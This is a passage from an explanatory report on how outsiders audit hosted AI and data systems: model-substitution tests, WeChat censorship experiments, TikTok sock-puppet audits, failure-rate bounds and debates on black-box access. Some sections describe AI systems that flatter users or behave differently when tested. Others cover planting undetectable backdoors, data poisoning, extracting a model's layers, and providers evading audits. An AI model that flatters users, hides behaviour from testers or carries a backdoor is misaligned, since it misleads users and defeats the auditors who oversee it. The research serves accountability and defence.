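6. Conclude that the distributions differ if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.05. With that limit, the test will wrongly flag about one honest service in 20.

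The formula for the distance is:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here k is the number of matching positions, y and y′ are continuations from the reference copy, z and z′ are continuations from the service, and E is the average. The distance is close to zero if both sides run the same model, because matches are then as common between the samples as within them. It grows if the service runs something different, since there are fewer matches between the samples.

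The team tried the test on models it had altered, for example by quantising (rounding) their weights or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 10 continuations per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. It detected the mildest rounding, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, much less often. It nearly always detected swaps to a completely different model, but only about three-quarters of swaps between close relatives such as Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B.

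Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, in the summer of 2024. The nine providers all offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so the team could run its own reference copies. The team tolerated 16-bit rounding because it is common practice, and used a stricter p-value limit of 0.01. Each test cost less than a dollar.

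Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Its answers were less varied than the reference copy's, which a changed randomness setting could also cause, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that Perplexity had swapped the model.

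Passing the test does not prove that a model is unaltered either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Quantised, mixed and substituted models

Later studies found that quantisation is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Standard exams were little help, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.17 per cent on a general knowledge test and its quantised version 77.84. Gao's test caught quantisation in smaller models less than a fifth of the time, much worse than the earlier median suggests.

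A provider can make detection even harder by using the cheaper version for only some requests. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, Cai and colleagues found that the test flagged the service about 5 per cent of the time, which is as often as it would flag an honest service. They also turned randomness off and compared several providers' answers with those from their own local copies, and the answers never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software are probably enough to cause this, so an auditor who treats any mismatch as fraud will accuse honest providers.

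Swaps between different models are much easier to detect. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms on 16 endpoints that served the advertised model. In simulations where 15 per cent of requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution in 95 per cent of cases.

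*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the test to five questions, each asking the model to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The auditor asks each question 50 times, compares the counts with stored counts from the developer's own API, and combines the five results into one p-value. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models the team priced. The test reliably separated 16 recent models, including closely related ones.

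In simulations, the team also used the same counts to estimate what share of requests a service was diverting. When the service diverted half of them, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and under 2 points with 500. The team hasn't yet tried this on a live service that mixes models.

Miao and colleagues also changed the instructions and settings while keeping the model the same. Their test then rejected some honest services almost every time, including DeepSeek Flash with a system prompt asking for lowercase answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the time after minor changes. A failed test can therefore mean that a reseller has added a hidden system prompt, which is less serious than selling a cheap model under an expensive one's name.

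There is good evidence that some resellers misrepresent their models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. A fingerprinting tool matched 11 of the endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model.

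The team checked the tool on endpoints it had set up with known models. The tool wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while Gao's test wrongly flagged 4.67 per cent and missed 18.67 per cent. These error rates are too low to explain 11 mismatches out of 24. But Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports but does not prove a model's identity, and that their findings do not establish what the operators intended.

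A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform badly. The endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash all matched the right model, but they answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own API. The team could not determine the cause. Resellers could cheat by training a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, as researchers did in GhostPrint, an experiment cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026).

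### Services without a reference copy

For an open model such as Llama, an auditor can download the weights and run a reference copy. Some tests require such a copy, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's API. An auditor can use that API to catch a dishonest reseller, but not to check the developer itself.

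The auditor can still compare a service with its own past. Chauvin and colleagues did this with log probabilities, which some APIs return with the text and which show how much probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for the next token. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. A sudden shift in the averages suggested that something had changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year.

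The team found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, nearly all involving open models. The method couldn't distinguish a new model from a new system prompt or different hardware. When the team asked some of the providers, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that needs only the text of the replies. They look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the reply varies between them even with the randomness setting at zero. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. The team monitored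 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight.

One of the eight matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January the company had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size. The test had detected the change but had not identified the new model, which was named only in the changelog.

An auditor with stored fingerprints of other models can sometimes identify a substitute model without the provider's help. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, five answers per question were enough to pick the right substitute from 15 candidates 98 per cent of the time. If the real substitute isn't among the candidates, the method selects the closest one.

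All these tests rely on the service treating an auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Providers can also block the cheapest checks, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there.

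Cai and colleagues think secure hardware is the most promising solution. A protected area of the processor would certify which model produced a reply. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this slowed the service by less than 3 per cent. The provider would have to install the hardware and agree to offer the certificates.

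## Experiments that query a hosted system

An operator's servers can process people's data in ways that don't show up in the app's code, its traffic or a model's replies. Outsiders can detect some of this processing by changing one thing about what they send, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the system's output changes. They need an account and somewhere to observe the effect, but they don't need the operator's code.

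### How Citizen Lab traced files through WeChat

WeChat, a messaging app from the Chinese company Tencent, had 1.15 billion monthly users in late 2019. It censors accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, including by blocking files on forbidden subjects. Users registered elsewhere could send one another the same files freely and had no reason to think anyone was checking them. The experiments in Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) showed that WeChat was analysing these files too and using the results to censor people in China.

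The experiments exploited a delay in the censorship. WeChat could not determine in real time whether a document was politically sensitive, so it kept a list of the MD5 hashes of files it had already judged sensitive, and blocked a document on arrival only if its hash was on the list. A new document got through the first time. WeChat then analysed it and, if it was sensitive, added its hash to the list. If WeChat blocked a document on arrival, it must therefore have analysed the same file before.

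Citizen Lab set up two group chats. One had three accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers, and the other had two Canadian accounts and one from mainland China. The test for documents had three steps:

1. Write a Word document that names Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and add 64 random characters. The random text gives the file a hash that WeChat has never seen.
2. Send the document in the all-Canadian chat.
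3. Send the same document in the mixed chat, and check whether the Chinese account receives it.

The team ran this test once on each of three days in November and December 2019, and WeChat blocked the document every time. Three trials alone would be weak evidence, but around the same dates the team sent at least 100 new documents directly to a Chinese account, and WeChat blocked none of them on first sending.

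The team needed a larger experiment for images because WeChat had begun to block some new images immediately. It made copies of a cartoon in memory of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, adding random data to the end of each file to change its hash but not the visible image. It sent 60 copies to the Canadian chat and, a minute later, to the mixed chat, where WeChat blocked all 60. It sent another 60 directly to the mixed chat, and WeChat blocked 49. A chi-squared test, which compares counts with what chance would produce, gave a p-value of 0.00078.

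The last test used a known flaw in MD5 that lets people construct two different pictures with the same hash. The team made 20 pairs, each with a sensitive picture and a harmless one. It sent the sensitive pictures in the Canadian chat, then the harmless ones in the mixed chat, and WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures. The team then made 20 new pairs and sent only the harmless pictures, all of which arrived.

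This is strong evidence of cause and effect. The harmless pictures contained nothing a censor would object to, so WeChat must have blocked them because of their hashes. Those hashes could only have got onto the list through the sensitive twins, which the team had sent nowhere except the Canadian chat. If the team had only observed that files popular abroad were blocked in China, there could have been other explanations, such as censors following the same news. Citizen Lab ruled these out by creating files that existed nowhere else and choosing which ones to send through the Canadian chat first.

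The team also tested WeChat's recall feature, which lets users withdraw a message within two minutes of sending it. WeChat's support pages advised users in the European Union to remove personal information this way. The team recalled five sensitive documents immediately after sending them in the Canadian chat, and an hour later WeChat still blocked all five in the mixed chat. Five more trials with a Belgian phone number and a connection through Belgium gave the same result.

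These experiments established the fifth of the six claims that lead from code to a harmed person, that the server uses the data. Neither Cure53's work on the IJOP app nor the interception of Glovo's traffic had established this. Citizen Lab succeeded because WeChat's treatment of one group of users had an effect that another group could see. Many uses of data have no such effect. If WeChat had only stored the results of its analysis, the experiments would have found nothing.

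The results also do not show how long the practice had been going on or whether WeChat linked a hash to the person who sent the file, and the experiments could not show Tencent's justification for the practice. Citizen Lab wrote to the company's international data protection office in January 2020, sent a reminder in February, and had received no reply when it published.

### Paired inputs and test accounts

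Investigators can test many kinds of system by changing one attribute of the input and comparing the outputs. They can give a hiring model two CVs that are identical except for the name, or ask a chatbot the same question as a man and as a woman. If the outputs differ consistently, the attribute caused the difference, even though the investigators can't see how.

Recommendation systems are harder to test this way because what they show depends on an account's history. Investigators therefore create "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as users and build up a history. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether TikTok was matching advertising to teenagers' interests. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to show minors advertising based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote,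 so an influencer's paid endorsement usually falls outside the definition.

The team created pairs of accounts with the same gender and interest. In each pair, one account had a date of birth that made it 16 or 17 years old, and the other had one that made it 20 or 21. The accounts spent a day searching for their topic and watching, liking and saving matching videos. Then, in December 2025, the two accounts in each pair used TikTok at the same time for an hour a day over 10 days, through connections in Germany. A language model decided which videos matched the account's interest, and the account skipped the rest. Afterwards, a second model examined three frames from each video to identify advertising and its topic.

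| Interest | Videos shown to minor | Share with advertising | Videos shown to adult | Share with advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 651 | 26.0% | 1,088 | 22.6% |
| Fitness | 876 | 5.1% | 2,341 | 22.8% |
| Gaming | 868 | 5.9% | 1,271 | 23.7% |

The accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising of some kind. To measure profiling, the team took the share of an account's advertising that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60 per cent of the advertising shown to a minor's beauty account concerned beauty, against 20 per cent for minors' accounts with other interests, the effect would be 40 percentage points.

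Solarova and colleagues found no sign that TikTok profiled minors for formal advertisements, the ones it is paid to show. But promotional videos from creators and brands closely matched the minors' interests, especially when the videos were unlabelled. This match was five to eight times as strong as for formal advertisements shown to adults. TikTok therefore appeared to comply with the DSA while showing teenagers advertising chosen to suit them.

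This conclusion is plausible, since a recommendation system that can't recognise an unlabelled advertisement would handle it like any other video. The size of the effect is less certain because each combination of age and interest had only one account, so a quirk of one account could look like an effect of age. The team saw this risk in a fourth pair of accounts, which were interested in politics. Both drifted into AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which the model classified badly, and the team dropped them.

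Mistakes in identifying advertising could also exaggerate the effect. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's label for about nine in ten. If the model mistook some ordinary videos for unlabelled advertising, those videos would tend to match the account's interests, because the whole feed does.

A test account is useful only if the platform has inferred the interests it is meant to have. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes how a team trained 25 accounts to appear politically left-leaning or right-leaning, then checked whether the videos TikTok recommended to each one matched. The team retrained accounts that failed the check and excluded any that failed again. Without this check, a finding that TikTok treats both sides alike might only mean that TikTok had not inferred the accounts' politics. But excluding accounts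 limits the findings to users whose politics TikTok can easily infer.

### Donated records

Sock puppets behave more simply than people do, so researchers who need realistic data can ask users to donate their own records. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and passed them to the researchers. The files included every message, when it was sent and which model answered. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses the same donations to study ChatGPT's memory feature. This would be hard with new accounts because they have no past conversations.

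Donated records show what happened to real people, but the researcher can't change one detail and see what happens. The people who donate may also be unusual. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compares ChatGPT users who donated to a follow-up study with others who did not. Both groups typically had about one conversation every four days. This similarity is reassuring, but everyone compared was already an established user who had agreed to take part in research. Over three-quarters of the donors also used another chatbot at least monthly, and their ChatGPT histories would not include those conversations.

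The way researchers recruit donors limits what they can conclude. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Researchers can use the logs to study how such conversations develop, but not to estimate how common they are, because they selected participants who reported harm. Filtering can also shrink the sample. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role play unconnected with the user's real identity.

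### The same chatbot through two routes

Most published tests of chatbots use the API, since software can send it thousands of prompts cheaply. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company adds a system prompt and may add filters, search or memory. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether API results also hold on the website. Between March and May 2026, the team sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both.

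The prompts came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most covered general knowledge and reasoning, and others tested for social bias and flattery. The flattery test used 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, each paired with a rewritten version that reversed who was in the wrong. A chatbot that sides with the writer in both versions is flattering people, whichever answer is right.

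The team tried to rule out other explanations for any difference. It sent each prompt by both routes, seconds apart, so an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. It used a new chat for every prompt, with memory and other personalisation switched off. The team repeated the whole set five times and rotated the accounts.

On average, models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. The gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Some individual gaps were far larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the flattery test on the website, so measuring flattery through the API would have seriously underestimated how much of it users encountered. Rankings also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points on one reasoning test through the API but scored slightly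 below it on the website.

The team could not find the cause. Adding published copies of the companies' system prompts to the API made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but hardly narrowed the gap in scores. Each company might also have run a slightly different model on its website, which outsiders could not check. The study is still good evidence that an auditor who tests the API should not describe the results as findings about the app.

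Personal history adds further variation. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 Americans to paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and compared the answers with those the same models gave to repeated API queries. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time through the API but only 35 per cent of the time in people's accounts. The experiment did not separate the effect of each user's history from that of the app, and the later study's findings suggest that the app may account for some of the difference.

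### What 1,000 clean queries allow

Suppose that an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts and sees no harmful answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because rare failures are easy to miss. If the chatbot fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent. At any higher failure rate, the auditor would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Solving for p gives:

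p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 queries without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent, so a service that handles ten million queries a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day without contradicting the audit.

| Queries without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
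| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A single failure in 1,000 queries would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent. Halving the bound takes twice as many queries, and websites limit how fast anyone can send them. To stay within the companies' limits, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries in three hours. At that rate, sending 3 million queries in one stream would take nearly seven years.

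Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the test queries are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are.

**Personalisation.** Auditors usually test with new accounts, while most users have a conversation history. Angelina Wang and her co-authors gave GPT-4o mini 514 exam questions, with and without a real person's earlier conversation placed before them. For 23 per cent of the questions, adding the history produced at least one answer that had not appeared in ten attempts without it. Even if an audit finds no failures with new accounts, failures that depend on a user's history could still be common.

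**Randomness.** A model can answer the same prompt well one day and badly the next, so asking once is not enough. But repeating a prompt is a poor substitute for finding new ones, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent queries as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of times the auditor repeats each prompt, and ρ measures how alike the repeated results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 1,000 queries consist of 10 prompts asked 100 times each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 20 independent queries, so the bound rises from 0.3 per cent to roughly 15 per cent.

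**Silent updates.** The bound applies only to the system as it was during the test, and an audit that takes weeks may mix results from several versions. WeChat had changed how it blocked images since Citizen Lab's earlier research, and the team discovered this only because it checked again before starting.

**Unrepresentative prompts.** Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's conversations involve someone in a mental health crisis, and the auditor's prompts include no such cases. The chatbot could fail in every one of those conversations and still pass the audit. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 100,000 failures a day. Auditors can look for failures by choosing many risky prompts, but the share that fail is then a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use.

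The auditor also has to recognise failures. If an automated grader catches only 80 per cent of harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers increases by a quarter. A system that behaves differently under test can pass any number of queries and still give harmful answers in ordinary use.

These problems matter much less when an auditor finds a failure than when the auditor finds none. One well-documented harmful answer proves that the system can produce it, and a controlled comparison like Citizen Lab's can prove that a practice exists without measuring how common it is.

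### Audits as hypothesis tests

That asymmetry has legal consequences, because somebody has to decide what to assume when the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the rule as a quantity g that must not exceed zero. For a hiring model that may not favour one group by more than a margin η, for example:

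g = |r₁ − r₂| − η

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group that the model selects. If it selects 30 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other, and the margin is 5 points, then g is 3 points and the model breaks the rule.

The auditor then chooses a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption. The burden of proof is on the auditor if the null hypothesis is that the system complies, and on the company if the null hypothesis is that it does not.

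Whether the law presumes compliance or a breach can decide the outcome of an audit. Suppose a rule limits harmful answers to 0.3 per cent, and an audit finds none in 1,000 independent queries. If the law presumes compliance, the company passes, but it would also have passed after ten clean queries, or none, so the pass itself is not evidence of compliance. If the law presumes a breach, the company passes because 1,000 clean queries are just enough to reject that presumption at the 5 per cent level, whereas 900 would not be.

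New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. The city's guidance asks for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but does not specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that if the law presumes compliance, employers have a reason to provide as little data as possible. The requirement may also be impossible for a fair tool to meet, because a statistical test can only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it.

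Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Someone who tests a compliant system for 20 separate faults at the 5 per cent significance level should expect one false alarm on average. Wang, Baumann and colleagues adjusted for this when they made 63 comparisons between websites and APIs.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need black-box access at minimum. They consider three alternatives: the training data, the training procedure, and the model's design without its weights. None of these determines how the finished model behaves, since developers can produce very different models from the same data or design. Queries test the model itself. They also let auditors try situations that haven't arisen yet, reuse the same test on different systems, and avoid exposing trade secrets. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also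 inspecting every component.

The argument makes a convincing case for query access as a minimum. An auditor who has read all the documents but can't run the system is in a poor position to say what it does. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that someone harmed by a decision may need more than a test result to challenge it. But they overstate the case when they write that the results of such audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. The flattery results for Claude Haiku show that a company can give auditors genuine access to a model and still leave them with a misleading picture of the product. A legal right to query should therefore cover the product people use as well as its API.

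### Recovering the model itself

With enough queries, outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part or all of a model. This works best with simple ones. A logistic regression, a common kind of scoring model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of inputs and w is the list of weights. Anyone who knows p can reverse the last step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals w·x + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in w and b. A model with 10 inputs has 11 unknown numbers, so 11 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them all.

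In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML by querying them. Both services let customers train models and offer them to others, and the team attacked models it had trained in its own accounts. It copied one on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the team tested. Returning only the model's decision, without probabilities, made copying up to 100 times slower but did not prevent it.

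Copying a simple model could be very useful for accountability, because the copy shows exactly how much each input counts. However, controlling the inputs is difficult. Glovo's excellence score combined only four factors, so in principle a few observations could have revealed their weights, but couriers could not choose the values of factors such as customer feedback.

Large language models have far too many weights for this method. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues nevertheless recovered one layer of several OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Before choosing a token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Its final layer produces these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, and developers often keep it secret.

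The attack works because the long list of scores contains no more independent information than the short one. Points on a flat sheet of paper each have three coordinates, but two directions are enough to describe them all, however many points there are. Similarly, a model's lists of scores vary in only as many independent directions as its hidden width. The team collected scores for many random prompts and counted the directions. With an open model called Pythia, the count rose with each new query until it reached 2,048, the model's width, and then stopped. The same calculation yields the final layer's weights, but altered by an unknown linear transformation.

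OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, but a setting called logit bias let customers make chosen tokens more likely. The team used it to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, which let it work through the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, it recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked the team not to publish.

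The team had warned the companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both restricted the combined use of log probabilities and logit bias, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer found that logit bias still affected what the model wrote but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned. The change also affected others who relied on the old behaviour for legitimate work.

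Log probabilities can still reveal technical details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 log probabilities from one request to identify the number format a model used for its scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to detect one kind of bottleneck just beneath the final layer. But Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover a second layer, because the steps between layers are not linear.

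These results reveal little about how a model treats people. The hidden width roughly indicates a model's size, but two models of the same width can give opposite answers. The final layer only turns the output of the earlier layers into scores for words. Whether a chatbot refuses a request, flatters a user or favours one group depends mostly on those earlier layers and on the system prompt and filters that the company adds. An outside investigator still has to compare the chatbot's answers to study those effects.

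## Theory and controlled trials on the limits of outside testing

Query experiments usually rely on the system treating testers like everyone else. Even the upper bound of roughly 3/n on the failure rate, when n tests have found no failures, depends on this. Researchers have studied what happens when the assumption fails by proving theorems and by planting secrets in models for others to find. Their results are relevant to a dispute about how much access an auditor needs.

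### The case against black-box audits

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least query access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, agree that queries are useful but think a rigorous audit also needs the model's weights and "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They make five main objections to relying on queries alone.

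Their first objection is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they pick the ones that seem relevant and miss failures they did not think of.

The second limit is that queries test the whole product at once. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if another product uses the same model without the filter.

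Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Their fourth objection is that methods that explain a decision by changing the inputs often fail to identify its real cause, and language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced them. Finally, a list of bad answers gives a developer little help in fixing the problem, because training the model on those examples may not fix the underlying fault. This matters less to journalists and unions, who need to establish that a fault exists but don't have to repair it.

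An auditor with the weights can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, as the researchers who attacked Apple's NeuralHash did. They can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability survived safety training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

Inspecting a model's internal activity might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and look for pandering, but one with access to the weights can test whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that activity to distinguish the two groups, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to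 their politics.

Outsiders can sometimes use these methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

### What the objections leave standing

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that a system affects people through its behaviour, which queries measure directly. Paired CVs, for example, can prove that a hiring tool discriminates against women without explaining how its weights produce the result. The hidden bias in the third objection would matter mainly because it could lead to unfair decisions in other cases, and an auditor can look for those with more queries.

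Documents are weaker evidence because, as Cen and Alur point out, they don't determine how the finished model behaves. Developers can exploit this. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares two ways of manipulating a model before an audit. If a developer edits the model's parameters by hand, an auditor with the code and training data can detect the change. But if the developer trains many models and presents the one that suits its purposes, an auditor could not detect the selection even by repeating the training with the same code and data. The comparison assumes that fear of penalties will keep developers from falsifying their documents outright.

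Having a model's weights does not guarantee that anyone can understand them. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses them for monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If the developers' own specialists can't fully explain a model, an auditor with a few weeks of access is unlikely to do so.

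This reply works well for questions about how a system usually treats people, but less well when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour or when the system can tell it is being tested.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a hidden backdoor that only people with a secret key can use. They can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but those are very unlikely to contain such a change.

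The team proved two main results. One concerns black-box access and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. A dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find it with queries. "Efficient" means that the work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem, which covers any testing an auditor could realistically carry out. Even a tester who can query both the original model and the altered one can't find an input on which they differ. Seeing examples of applications altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help a tester create new ones.

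The other result concerns white-box access. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, an efficient tester can't distinguish a clean model from one with a backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. The proof applies only to particular kinds of simple model and does not cover the way companies train large language models.

Ordinary audits can still work despite the black-box result. If nobody without the key can find an input on which the two models differ, the altered model treats ordinary applicants as the original would, so an auditor who compares approval rates for men and women will get the right answer. But the auditor can't rule out that a few people with a key get special treatment. The white-box result means that handing over the weights would not always settle this, so Casper and colleagues' remedy has limits too.

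Both theorems show that such backdoors are possible, not that any company has planted one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making backdoors harmless instead of trying to detect them, for example by adding random noise to each application before the model processes it. The noise must be large enough to disrupt the secret changes but small enough to preserve legitimate decisions. Only the model's operator can add it.

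Backdoors can be easier to expose when an attacker plants them by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on those examples, it can't be both easy to install and impossible to reconstruct. Training the model on the examples amounts to learning the rule, so anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too.

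Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A defender could reconstruct the rule whenever the attack worked, and the attack failed when the rule was too hard to reconstruct. The result assumes that the defender has the weights and many examples that set off the backdoor, and an outside investigator will often have neither. This finding also doesn't apply to the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, which an attacker plants by other means.

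### Why one person can't check an explanation

European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. But an explanation from a company's server is hard to check, because the person receives only the decision and the stated reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their shoes.

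Le Merrer and Trédan considered a service that uses characteristics it wants to hide, such as age or nationality, along with legitimate ones. They proved that a user can never expose a lie just by checking whether the explanation for a single decision fits their own details and is consistent with the decision. The service can always invent a rule that uses only legitimate characteristics and gives the same result. If the possible answers are yes and no, half of all possible legitimate rules give that result.

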